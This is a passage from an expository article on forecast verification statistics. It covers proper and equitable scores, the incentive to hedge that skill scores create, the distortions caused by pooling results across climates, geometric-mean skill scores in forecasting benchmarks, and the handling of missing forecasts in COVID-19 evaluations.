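The same method can estimate the score for any other ensemble size, so an evaluator can compare a ten-member system with a fifty-member one as if both had fifty. It also works for the CRPS, where the sampling penalty is the average difference between two members divided by 2M. If two members differ by 3 degrees on average, using only ten members adds 0.15 degrees to the expected CRPS.

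Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that the usual Brier score can favour the wrong ensemble, which is another reason to correct it. Suppose an event has a 25% chance and the ensemble has one member. If that member predicts the event with the correct 25% probability, its expected Brier score is 0.375, but it would get a better expected score, 0.25, by never predicting the event. Never predicting the event is still best with two members, and with eight members the best probability is 21%. The CRPS has the same problem. If the outcome has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best two-member ensemble comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.38.

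A fair score, in Ferro's sense, has its best expected value when the ensemble members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The corrected Brier score is fair if the members are independent. Oddly, it gives a ten-member ensemble a penalty of zero whether nine or all ten members are right. When members are correlated, the right correction depends on how they are correlated, and for some kinds of dependence no useful fair score exists.

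Whether to correct the score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Weigel describes the ordinary score as the actual skill of the raw ensemble forecasts and the debiased score as the "true" skill of the forecasting system. But the sampling error still affects anyone who receives a probability based on ten members. Tippett sees no problem with the effect of ensemble size when comparing the quality of forecasts, because a larger ensemble does improve them. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends a correction when comparing systems with different ensemble sizes, or when judging the distribution from which the ensemble is drawn.

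The choice may make little difference. For seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, Ferro reports that the corrected scores were about 5% lower than the originals and usually ranked the two systems the same way. The choice matters more when skill is close to zero, as it often is in seasonal forecasting.

### Can every uninformative forecast get the same score?

Different constant forecasts still get different scores after the correction for ensemble size. A score is called equitable if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected value under climatology. Gandin and Murphy introduced the term in 1992 for forecasts of categories, such as "wet" or "dry". An equitable score also gives random forecasts this expected value, because a random forecast is a random choice among constant ones.

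In 2008 Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a large class of scores for yes-or-no events can't be both proper and equitable. Their proof covers scores that are averages of a separate penalty for each forecast. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for forecasting p if the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty if it doesn't, and suppose that both change smoothly with p. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

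(1 − q) S₀(p) + q S₁(p)

If the score is proper, this is lowest when p = q. The slope with respect to p must be zero there, whatever the forecaster believes, so for every p between 0 and 1

(1 − p) S₀′(p) + p S₁′(p) = 0

If the score is equitable, the expected penalty under climatology is the same for every constant forecast. Its slope must be zero everywhere:

(1 − π) S₀′(p) + π S₁′(p) = 0

The first equation makes the ratio of the two slopes −p/(1 − p), which changes with the forecast, while the second makes it a constant, −π/(1 − π). When p differs from π, both equations can hold only if both slopes are zero. Each penalty would then be flat on either side of π and, because it is continuous, the same for every forecast.

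The Brier score has slopes of 2p and −2(1 − p), so it satisfies the first equation but not the second. The absolute error has slopes of 1 and −1, so it satisfies the second equation if π is one half, but it is improper, as the first section showed.

The theorem applies to skill scores with a fixed reference. It doesn't cover those that use sample climatology, because each outcome then affects the reference for all the forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict extends to these as well, but did not prove it. They considered propriety more important and equitability largely irrelevant for probabilities. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, similarly thought it appropriate for constant and random forecasts to score differently, because they are equally uninformative but only climatology is perfectly calibrated.

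### A score that is both

The proof leaves open the possibility of a penalty that jumps at p = π. In August 2026 Taggart and Loveday published a family of scores that are both proper and equitable, and the version for yes-or-no events has just such a jump. The penalty is

π if p > π and the event does not happen
1 − π if p ≤ π and the event happens
0 otherwise

Under climatology, a constant forecast has an expected penalty of π(1 − π) whether it is above π or at or below it, so the score is equitable. It is also proper. For example, if π is 0.2 and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while reporting 0.2 or less gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

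But reporting 0.21 or 0.99 also gives an expected penalty of 0.14. All that matters about the forecast is whether it is above or below climatology, so a slightly raised chance scores the same as near certainty. The score is proper, since no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper, since many false reports do equally well.

The same thing happens with whole distributions. Taggart and Loveday consider a place where the daily maximum temperature has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster who believes that tomorrow's maximum has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 4. Their score depends only on whether each quantile of the forecast is above or below the matching climatological quantile. A forecast that matches this belief therefore has the same expected score as one with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 1,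 or one with a mean of about 21 and a standard deviation of 9.

The theorem therefore does not apply to these scores, but they are poor measures of the accuracy of probabilities. To treat all uninformative forecasts alike, they must also treat some very bad forecasts like good ones.

### SEEPS and rainfall

Equitable scores are widely used for single-number forecasts. One of them, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), is commonly used to test rainfall forecasts from both conventional and machine-learning weather models. It sorts daily rainfall into dry (up to 0.2 mm), light and heavy. The boundary between light and heavy is set for each location so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. A perfect forecast has a penalty of 0, and every constant forecast has an expected penalty of 1.

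To give constant forecasts equal scores, SEEPS must impose a large penalty for missing a rare category. Where 80% of days are dry, a forecast of "dry" receives a penalty of 10 if heavy rain falls, while a forecast of "heavy" receives about 1.2 if the day is dry.

Taggart and Loveday show how this affects the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of a dry day, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. The expected SEEPS penalties, worked out from their scoring formula, are:

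| Share of days that are usually dry | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "light" | Forecast "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

In the wet climate, the best forecast is "dry", although there is a 60% chance of rain. In the dry climate, it is "heavy", although the chance of heavy rain is only 10%.

In a larger example, Taggart and Loveday imagined a band of showers passing over nine places with different climates. The rainfall distribution was the same everywhere, with a median of 2.5 mm. To get the best expected SEEPS score, a forecaster had to predict more than about 6 mm where it rains on 40% of days or fewer, and no more than 0.2 mm where it rains on 70% or more. A weather model could therefore improve its score by producing too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

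Supporters of equitable scores have argued that these scores discourage biased forecasts and bring the spread of the forecasts closer to that of the observations. Taggart and Loveday tested the second claim for a normally distributed quantity. Forecasts of the mean varied less than the observations, while forecasts optimal for equitable scores varied more. In both of their single-number tests, the spread of the mean forecasts was closer to that of the observations. Taggart and Loveday recommend first choosing a directive, such as "report the mean", and then using a scoring function consistent with it.

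### Skill as beating the best constant forecast

Taggart and Loveday think it is a mistake to call all constant and random forecasts equally unskilful. These forecasts all lack discrimination, which means they can't separate the cases in which the event is likely from those in which it isn't. But some are better calibrated than others, so the best constant forecast may be a more meaningful baseline for skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson had similarly suggested in 2008 that a skilful forecast should beat the best unskilful one. With the Brier score, the best unskilful forecast is always a constant, because random variation increases the expected penalty.

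For a proper score, the best constant forecast is the event's true long-run frequency. The proposal therefore gives the ordinary skill score against climatology, but with a clearer meaning for zero. It is a sensible standard for people who use the probabilities exactly as they receive them. If the expected skill score is negative, they could do better on that scoring rule by using the long-run frequency instead.

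Requiring a forecast to beat a constant forecast is too strict as a test for useful information. Mason's overconfident rainfall forecasts fail this test, although moving them closer to 50% would make them pass. The test can also be too lenient, since a forecast that beats every constant may still score worse than persistence or a seasonal average. Evaluators would also still have to choose whether to set the constant from past records or from the sample.

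Jolliffe and Stephenson also suggest avoiding the argument by dropping the word "skill" and reporting the scores of the competing systems. Evaluators could still rank the systems without deciding which forecasts count as having no skill.

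## Can a forecaster raise a skill score by misreporting a belief?

A forecaster can sometimes raise a skill score a lot by misreporting a belief. An honest report gives the lowest expected Brier score, but a skill score divides that score by the reference's, which usually depends on what happens. If climatology gives an event a 10% chance, its Brier score is 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't. Dividing by these scores makes a forecaster's errors count much less when the event happens, so reporting too low a probability can raise the expected skill score. Meteorologists call such misreporting hedging.

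### Skill calculated for each forecast

The incentive to hedge is strongest when an evaluator calculates a skill score for every single forecast and then averages them. Let c be climatology's probability, q the forecaster's belief and p the report. The skill score for one forecast is

1 − (1 − p)²/(1 − c)² if the event happens
1 − p²/c² if it does not

The forecaster gives these two outcomes probabilities of q and 1 − q, and so expects a skill score of

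1 − a(1 − p)² − bp², where a = q/(1 − c)² and b = (1 − q)/c²

This is highest where its slope, 2a(1 − p) − 2bp, is zero. The best report is therefore

p = a/(a + b)

Suppose c is 0.1. If a forecaster believes the event has a 10% chance, a is 0.123 and b is 90, so the best report is about 0.14%. The best report rises to about 0.5% if the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and reaches 50% only if the forecaster believes it is 98.8%.

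The forecaster who believes the probability is 10% agrees with climatology and knows nothing more. An honest report would score zero whether or not the event occurred, but the hedged report has an expected skill score of 88%.

The logarithmic score has the same problem. The best report is still a/(a + b), but with a = q/(−log c) and b = (1 − q)/(−log(1 − c)). A forecaster who believes 10% should report about 0.5%.

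The problem disappears when c is 0.5, because the reference forecast then gets the same penalty whether or not the event happens. *Kairosis* (2024), which tests a method of combining probability forecasts, notes this condition and averages skill scores calculated separately for each question.

### Skill calculated for a set of forecasts

Evaluators more often average the penalties first and divide once. Each outcome still affects the divisor, but only slightly if there are many forecasts. With c at 0.1, climatology's total penalty for K forecasts is 0.01K + 0.8n, where n is the number of events that happen. One more event raises the total from 0.01 to 0.81 if there is only one forecast, but from about 9 to 9.8 if there are a hundred.

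The table shows the best reports for a forecaster who regards the cases as independent and gives all the other events a 10% chance. The last column is for a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% in every case, the same as the climatological forecast, and hedges every time.

| Number of forecasts | Best report for a belief of 10% | Best report for a belief of 30% | Expected skill from hedging without any information |
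|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 27.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 29.8% | less than 0.001% |

Murphy found this pattern in 1973, when he compared an individual skill score with a collective one. The individual score could encourage considerable hedging, while the collective score generally encouraged only a little, and less as the number of forecasts grew. He judged the collective score approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

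That threshold is too low for rare events. If an event's climatological probability is 1%, a hundred forecasts have a 37% chance of containing no events, and the reference's penalty is then tiny. A forecaster who also believes 1% in every case maximizes the expected skill score, at about 36%, by reporting about 0.02%. With common events, ten forecasts may be enough to keep hedging modest. If the climatological probability and the forecaster's belief are both 40%, the best report is about 38%.

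The forecasts also need to be reasonably independent. If a hundred rain forecasts are for neighbouring towns on the same day, it could easily rain in all of them or none, so the divisor would vary much more than it would over a hundred separate days.

Hedging can raise a forecaster's expected skill score even though it usually lowers their rank. Forecasters who face the same cases and the same reference always rank in the same order by skill score as by Brier score, but the size of the lead changes from sample to sample. In the ten-forecast example, the hedger beats an honest forecaster only when no events happen, which has a 35% chance. The hedger's skill score is then 97%, compared with zero for the honest forecaster. In the other 65% of samples the hedger loses, but usually by only 7 to 17 percentage points.

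A prize for ranking first creates a different incentive to misreport, even if the score is proper. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. With a winner-takes-all prize, someone in second or third place near the end might forecast a certain win for a team they believe has a 55% chance, because only a bold forecast could put them in first place. MacKay was leading the first tournament with a few games to go, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than those he had calculated.

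MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance. That would stop people from reacting to the standings, although a winner-takes-all prize could still favour bold forecasts. For similar reasons, he argues that a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score, with no minimum score required to receive it.

### Which divisors keep the score proper?

Gneiting and Raftery state that skill scores are generally improper, even when the scoring rule behind them is proper. The exceptions are skill scores whose divisor doesn't depend on the outcomes.

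An evaluator could, for example, take the long-run frequency π from older records and always divide by climatology's expected Brier score, π(1 − π). Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that this skill score is proper, because dividing every penalty by the same constant leaves the best report unchanged. In MacKay's example, the reference assigns equal probabilities to a win, a draw and a loss, so its Brier score is the same whichever occurs.

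A drawback of a fixed divisor is that the reference no longer always scores zero. If π is 0.1 but the event happens in 15% of the sample, climatology's actual Brier score is 0.13. Dividing by the expected value of 0.09 gives climatology a skill score of −44% against itself.

Most skill scores divide by the reference's actual score on the same outcomes. This makes them improper even if the evaluator chose the reference's probabilities years earlier, unless the reference's penalty is the same for every outcome.

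With sample climatology, the outcomes also determine the reference's probability, f, which is the event's frequency in the sample. The divisor is f(1 − f). With ten forecasts, the divisor is 0.09 if the event happens once and 0.16 if it happens twice, so the same average penalty lowers the skill score almost twice as much when the event happens once. If there are no events, the divisor is zero and the skill score is undefined. As the sample grows, f varies less from sample to sample and the incentive to hedge fades.

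In 2004 Mason claimed that the Brier skill score was proper. Gneiting and Raftery reply that his argument relied on unjustified approximations and that the claim is generally incorrect. Jolliffe and Stephenson also call it an error. All four accept Murphy's weaker result that the score is asymptotically proper, so the benefit of hedging becomes negligible in large samples.

The name "Brier skill score" is therefore not enough to tell whether a score is proper. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents by replaying world events, includes a proof that its own Brier skill score is strictly proper. The proof covers forecasts that list only some of the possible answers and leave part of the probability unassigned.

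### Skill as a ratio of expected scores

Pohle and colleagues write that skill scores "incentivize the forecaster correctly", which seems to contradict Murphy. The difference is that they define skill as a ratio of expected scores:

1 − E[S_forecast]/E[S_reference]

Here neither the outcomes nor the forecaster's report can change the divisor. The only way to raise this skill score is to lower the expected penalty, and with a proper scoring rule the honest report does that best. Murphy was asking about the expected value of the skill score that an evaluator calculates from a sample:

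E[1 − S_forecast/S_reference]

The two can be very different. Suppose climatology says 10%, the forecaster believes 30%, and the forecaster is right.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Skill from expected scores | Expected skill of a single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.210 | 16% | −548% |
| 0.5% (hedged) | 0.297 | −19% | 63% |

Climatology's expected Brier score is 0.25 in this example, so the honest forecaster is more accurate than climatology and the hedger is less accurate. Averaging the skill scores of single forecasts would reverse this conclusion, no matter how many forecasts were included.

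Both claims are therefore correct. However, nobody can pay a forecaster according to expected scores, because they cannot be observed. With many cases, the two versions nearly agree if the evaluator averages the penalties before dividing. With few forecasts or a rare event, Murphy's warning is the claim that matters.

### Score differences

The simplest way to restore propriety is to leave out the division and use the score difference, S_reference − S_forecast. If the forecaster can't influence the reference, the report affects only S_forecast. The best report is therefore the one that minimises the expected S_forecast, which is the honest one if the scoring rule is proper. This holds for a single forecast as well as for a large sample.

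The score difference also has a useful interpretation. If the event's actual probability is θ, both expected Brier scores contain the term θ(1 − θ), which cancels out, and the expected score difference is

(c − θ)² − (p − θ)²

This is the reference's squared distance from the actual probability θ minus the forecast's. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, prove that the average score difference approaches the average of this quantity as the number of forecasts grows, even though nobody observes θ. Their proof allows θ to change from case to case and forecasters to learn from earlier outcomes.

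They used the result to compare US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, at different lead times. The Brier score was 0.125 one day ahead and 0.021 higher two days ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.031 for the difference. The two-day forecasts were therefore, on average, further from the actual probabilities.

Score differences are hard to compare between climates. Even a perfect forecaster can expect to beat climatology by only 0.09 where it rains on 10% of days, compared with 0.24 where it rains on 40%. Dividing the difference by π(1 − π), fixed in advance, makes these comparisons easier and keeps the score proper. The reference still scores exactly zero, but a perfect forecast no longer always scores 1. In the earlier sample, where the event happened in 15% of cases instead of 10%, a perfect forecast would score 0.13/0.09, or 1.44.

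### Winkler's skill score

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, found a way to make both ends of the scale fixed. He objected that the usual scoring rules treat a probability of one half as the least informative forecast, even where the event is rare. In his asymmetric rules, climatology can take that place. For the Brier score, the skill score of a single forecast is

((c − y)² − (p − y)²)/(1 − c)² if p ≥ c
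((c − y)² − (p − y)²)/c² if p < c

As before, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast equal to climatology always scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1.

The divisor still varies, but it depends on which side of climatology the forecast is on, and no longer on the outcome. A forecaster who believes q expects the numerator to be (c − q)² − (p − q)². This is highest when p = q. A forecast on the wrong side of climatology is further from q than c is, so its expected score is negative and the forecaster can't gain by switching to the other divisor. With c at 0.1, a forecaster who believes 30% expects a score of about 0.05 from an honest report and −4.7 from reporting 0.5%. (The divisor printed in Lai and colleagues' paper depends on the exact value of p, which would make the score improper. It appears to be a misprint.)

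Winkler tested his score on National Weather Service rain forecasts for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. According to Lai and colleagues, its correlation with the frequency of rain in each city was 0.44, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.87 for the Brier score. They then plotted skill against the frequency of rain for six cities, from Las Vegas to Portland, over 2005–2009. The slope was 0.95 for the ordinary skill score and 0.12 for Winkler's.

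Lai and colleagues take the weaker relationship as a sign that Winkler's score better reflects skill. That is plausible, but six cities is a small sample, and forecasters might really be more skilful in wetter places. The score is also volatile in dry climates, where c² is very small. If it rains on 5% of days, a single wet day after a forecast of 0% scores −39, while the best possible score for any day is 1. Lai and colleagues' confidence intervals were considerably wider for cities where it rained on fewer than 10% of days.

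For continuous quantities, Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, offer a proper score that adjusts for predictability without using a reference. Their scaled CRPS is

E|X − y|/E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by its own spread. On its own, this would favour very wide forecasts, so the second term adds a penalty for spread.

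Suppose one quantity has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast for each is off by the same small fraction of its standard deviation. The ordinary CRPS penalizes the error in the second forecast ten times as much as the error in the first, while the scaled CRPS penalizes both equally. Bolin and Wallin caution that equal weight isn't always desirable. In forecasts of disease cases by county, it would give each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. A scaled CRPS of zero also doesn't correspond to the performance of a reference forecast, so the scaled CRPS can replace a skill score only for some purposes.

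### Models that have no beliefs

An improper score can mislead the people who choose or tune a weather model, as Bröcker and Smith warned, even though the model itself can't deliberately hedge.

Choosing a model by its skill score is harmless if the evaluator tests all the candidates on the same cases and divides their average penalties by the same reference score, because the division doesn't change their ranking. The same is true of tuning a model on a fixed set of data.

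Tuning a model to maximise an average of many skill scores, each based on one forecast or a few, can distort its probabilities. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model forecasts a 30% chance of an event whose climatological probability is 10%. If its developers adjust such forecasts to maximise the average skill score of single forecasts, they will lower them to 0.5%. Averaging skill scores calculated separately for each station or month can cause a milder distortion if each station or month has few events.

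Other relative scores can also mislead developers. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) found that the Brier and logarithmic scores were suitable for choosing between models of rare events, but that a pairwise "gambling score" was not. The gambling score implicitly uses the average of the competing forecasts as its reference.

Taggart and Loveday argue that we shouldn't judge whether a score resists hedging by testing whether a particular change to existing forecasts improves it. Some researchers have claimed that equitable scores for categorical forecasts discourage hedging, but their claim covers only changes made to an existing forecasting system. It doesn't cover the forecasts people would produce if they aimed for the best score from the start, as developers do when they tune a model.

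Using different scores for different purposes, which Murphy considered in 1973, is one way to avoid the problem. Developers can tune a model with the Brier score or CRPS, and forecasters can be paid according to the same score, while readers still see the result as a skill score.

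## What goes wrong when results are pooled or averaged?

An event happens on 90% of days in one town and on 10% of days in another. A forecaster who always quotes each town's frequency has an expected Brier score of 0.09 in both. If an evaluator pools the results, with equally many days from each town, and uses the overall frequency of 50% as the reference, that reference scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill score is then 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 64%, although the forecasts never distinguish one day from another within a town.

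The 64% comes entirely from the difference between the towns. If π_k is the event's frequency in place k, and π is its frequency over equally many days from every place, the pooled reference has an expected Brier score of

π(1 − π) = mean of π_k(1 − π_k) + variance of π_k

The first term on the right, here 0.09, is the score of someone who forecasts each place's own frequency. The variance, here 0.16, is the extra penalty for ignoring which place a forecast is for.

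Pooling also gives good and mediocre forecasts similar skill scores. A forecaster whose penalties are 10% lower than those of the towns' own climatologies gets a pooled score of 68%, and one whose penalties are 20% lower gets 71%.

### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill once published a comparison in which wind forecasts five days ahead looked much more skilful than experience suggested. To show how this can happen, Hamill and Juras (*Measuring forecast skill*, 2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Daily maximum temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, with a mean of α on one and −α on the other. Each day's forecast for an island is an ensemble of 100 random draws from that island's climatology, and the event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero.

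The simulation covered 40,000 days per island for each value of α. The skill should always have been zero, but it rose steadily as the islands' climates moved apart. At an α of about 1.28, the event has the same frequencies as in the two towns, 90% and 10%.

The problem affected all three scores tested: the Brier skill score, the ROC skill score and the equitable threat score. The ROC skill score measures discrimination. It doubles the chance that a random day with the event had a higher forecast than a random day without it, counting ties as half, and then subtracts 1. The equitable threat score is for yes-or-no forecasts. It subtracts the number of hits expected by chance from both the number of hits and the number of cases in which the event was forecast or happened, then divides the first result by the second.

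For the two towns, the expected scores are:

| Score | Each town separately | Both towns pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.64 |
| ROC skill score | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equitable threat score | 0 | 0.47 |

The first two rows are for the forecaster who quotes each town's frequency, and the third is for someone who says "yes" at random with that frequency. Hamill and Juras expect the same problem with the ranked probability skill score and with other scores based on counts of hits and false alarms. Pooling different seasons or times of day can also cause this problem.

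In Hamill and Juras's second experiment, the forecasts for one island had real skill. The event was now a temperature above 2, and both islands had a mean temperature of zero. The forecasts for the first island were still random. Those for the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the observations, and Hamill and Juras increased the standard deviation of the temperature there from 1 to 3.

| Equitable threat score | Standard deviation of 1 on second island | Standard deviation of 3 on second island |
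|---|---|---|
| First island | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second island | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Simple average | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Pooled | 0.19 | 0.50 |

When the two islands had equal standard deviations, the pooled score was close to the average of their separate scores. Raising the second island's standard deviation made the event about nine times as common there. That island then supplied more than 98% of the hits and almost entirely determined the pooled score. If the forecasts had been good on the first island instead, pooling would have made the skill look too low. Hamill and Juras think overestimates are more common in practice.

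They also found a large effect in real rainfall forecasts. They scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, covering 25 winters across the contiguous United States. The pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415, but most places scored well below that. When they sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28.

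### Remedies for differing climates

The simplest remedy is to use each place's own climatology in the reference and then pool the penalties as before. This gives the forecaster in the two towns a skill score of zero. It doesn't give every place equal weight, however. If F_k and R_k are the total penalties of the forecast and the reference in place k, the pooled skill score is

1 − ΣF_k / ΣR_k = Σ w_k (1 − F_k/R_k), where w_k = R_k / ΣR_k

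Each place's skill score therefore counts in proportion to the reference forecast's penalty there. If two places have the same number of forecasts, one where it rains on 50% of days gets 84% of the weight and one where it rains on 5% gets 16%.

Hamill and Juras also suggest calculating a skill score for each place and averaging the scores, weighted only by the number of forecasts. Two places with skill scores of 0 and 1 then average 0.5, which they think may be closer to what forecasters expect. But the average can be unstable if some places have few events, and averaging skill scores can reward hedging. Pooling measures the share of the total penalty that the forecasts removed, while averaging measures skill at a typical place, so I would not call either set of weights correct in general.

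Another remedy is to change the event being forecast. "Warmer than the local median" has a frequency of 50% everywhere, so pooling does not distort the skill score. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that the new event may not answer the original question. For example, a forecast relative to the local median doesn't tell someone whether their pipes will freeze.

All these remedies need a good estimate of the local climate, so sample climatology is a poor choice when there are few cases. Hamill and Juras recommend putting climatological forecasts through the whole calculation and confirming that they score zero before scoring any real forecasts.

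### Averages of ratios

An evaluator who compares models on several tasks faces a similar choice. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 1. Their average errors are equal. But A's errors divided by B's are 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so A appears 25% worse than B. B's errors divided by A's are 2 and 0.5, so B also appears 25% worse than A.

The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, avoids this contradiction. For 0.5 and 2, it is the square root of their product, which is 1 whichever model is in the numerator.

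With an arithmetic mean of ratios, the choice of reference can also decide which model wins:

| Reference's errors | A's mean ratio | B's mean ratio | Geometric mean for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

A reference that does badly on the second task makes errors on that task look small, which helps A. With the geometric mean, the reference can't affect the ranking, because

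geometric mean of A/R = (geometric mean of A) / (geometric mean of R)

The denominator is the same for every model. Changing the reference rescales all the results by the same factor and leaves their order alone.

But geometric means of error ratios ignore the absolute size of the errors, so cutting one error from 0.02 to 0.01 exactly offsets doubling another from 100 to 200. They also favour models with erratic errors. If the reference's error is 1 on each of two tasks and a model's errors are 0.1 and 1.9, their average errors are the same, but the geometric mean of the model's ratios is 0.44, which gives it a skill score of 56%.

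An error of zero causes the most trouble because it makes the geometric mean zero. If each task were a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster could answer every question with certainty, get only one right, and still have a skill score of 100%. The risk is much smaller when each task's error is an average over many forecasts.

### How fev-bench combines 100 tasks

Benchmarks for AI models that forecast time series often use this kind of average. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 100 tasks in seven domains, including energy, retail and health, and uses the seasonal repeat as its reference. Its main error measure for probabilistic forecasts is a quantile score averaged over nine quantiles, with the penalties for each series first divided by that series' typical seasonal change in the past.

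One skill score averages a model's error over all the test periods in a task, then divides that average by the seasonal repeat's error on the same task. Ratios below 0.01 are raised to 0.01, and ratios above 100 are lowered to 100. The score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the 100 ratios. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses a similar score, with persistence as the reference.

Clipping, which limits the ratios, prevents one extreme result from determining the overall score. With clipping, a model that was perfect on one task and matched the reference on the other 99 would have a skill score of 4.5% instead of 100%. Clipping has a small drawback, which Shchur and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking is guaranteed to be independent of the reference only if no ratio reaches a limit.

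If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it is assigned the seasonal repeat's error, so the ratio of the two errors is 1. Suppose a model has a ratio of 0.6 on 90 tasks and fails on the other ten. Its skill score is 37%, compared with 40% if it had done equally well on all 100. This is a mild penalty, and if the model would have done worse than the seasonal repeat on a task, for example with twice the error, it gets a higher score by crashing than by finishing.

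Shchur and colleagues also report a win rate, the chance that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a random task. Extreme errors have little influence on it, but it ignores the size of each win and can change when new models are added. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark for European electricity forecasts, describes a similar problem with its own pairwise ratings, where several nearly identical versions of one model can reduce each other's wins and those of all the other models. The benchmark therefore always shows relative errors next to the ratings.

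### When forecasters skip cases

In the comparisons so far, every model forecast every case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams started forecasting late, missed weeks or covered only some places. They submitted their forecasts as sets of quantiles, which evaluators scored with the weighted interval score (WIS). The WIS is twice the average quantile score over a fixed set of quantiles and approximates the CRPS.

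A team's average WIS depends heavily on which weeks it forecasts. Scores tend to be lower when there are few cases (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026, *The influence of ensemble size and composition*), so a model that forecasts mainly in quiet periods gets a better average. Dividing by the baseline's score for the same weeks helps, but the baseline may be easier to beat in some weeks than in others.

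The usual solution is a tournament between pairs of models. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, give the full calculation:

1. For each pair of models, find the cases that both forecast, and divide one model's average WIS on those cases by the other's.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios against all the models, including itself.
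3. Divide by the baseline's geometric mean, so that the baseline scores 1.

The result is the relative WIS, and lower is better. If no forecasts are missing, it equals the model's average WIS divided by the baseline's, and subtracting it from 1 gives the ordinary skill score. Ray and colleagues found that using arithmetic means in the second step made very little difference to their results.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the combined forecast of all the teams had a relative WIS of 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Only 17 of the other 27 models had less error than the baseline.

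The method reduces the distortion from skipped cases but can't remove it. Suppose there are equally many quiet weeks and surge weeks, with these average scores:

| Model | Quiet weeks | Surge weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 |
| A | 8 | 50 |
| B | 8 | No forecasts |

A and B did equally well whenever both made forecasts. The table below shows how they compare under five ways of handling B's missing forecasts. Results are relative to the baseline, and lower is better.

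| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each model with the baseline on its own cases | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Use only the weeks that everyone forecast | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise relative WIS | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Give B the baseline's score in surges | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Give B the average of the other two scores in surges | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The pairwise method narrows the gap between A and B from 0.27 to 0.09. It still ranks A ahead because it counts A's larger lead over the baseline during surges, which B did not forecast. A's own result also worsens, from 0.53 to 0.61, only because B took part and skipped the surges.

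The more serious problem is that B's missing forecasts might have been terrible. If B had forecast the surges and scored 200 in them, its relative WIS would have been 1.89. Omitting those forecasts gives it 0.70, which makes it appear much better than the baseline. No calculation based on the submitted forecasts can distinguish a model that would have scored 200 from one that would have done as well as A.

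*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends first checking which forecasts are missing, since gaps matter when they are related to performance. It also advises comparing only models that have submitted at least half of the forecasts, to avoid pairs with no forecast targets in common. The evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts required submissions in at least 47 of 79 weeks, so any two models shared at least 15 weeks. Each weekly submission had to cover only 25 of 51 locations, however, so two models could in principle have met both requirements without ever forecasting the same location in the same week. The rankings held up when the evaluators changed the participation threshold.

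The same difficulty arises in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026), which uses pairwise comparisons for estimates of how common each variant is and warns that some comparisons may involve different sets of estimates.

Filling in missing scores gives evaluators more control over the incentives. *Handling missing forecasts*, R-universe's guide to the software that Bosse and colleagues describe, covers both this approach and removing cases that too few models forecast. The software can replace a missing score with the worst score, the average score or a reference model's score.

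*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which studies forecasting tournaments, multiplies each person's average accuracy score by the share of questions they answered. A score of zero means average accuracy, so this counts each skipped question as an average performance. That is reasonable for a study of past tournaments, but as a contest rule it would encourage people to skip questions they expect to do badly on.

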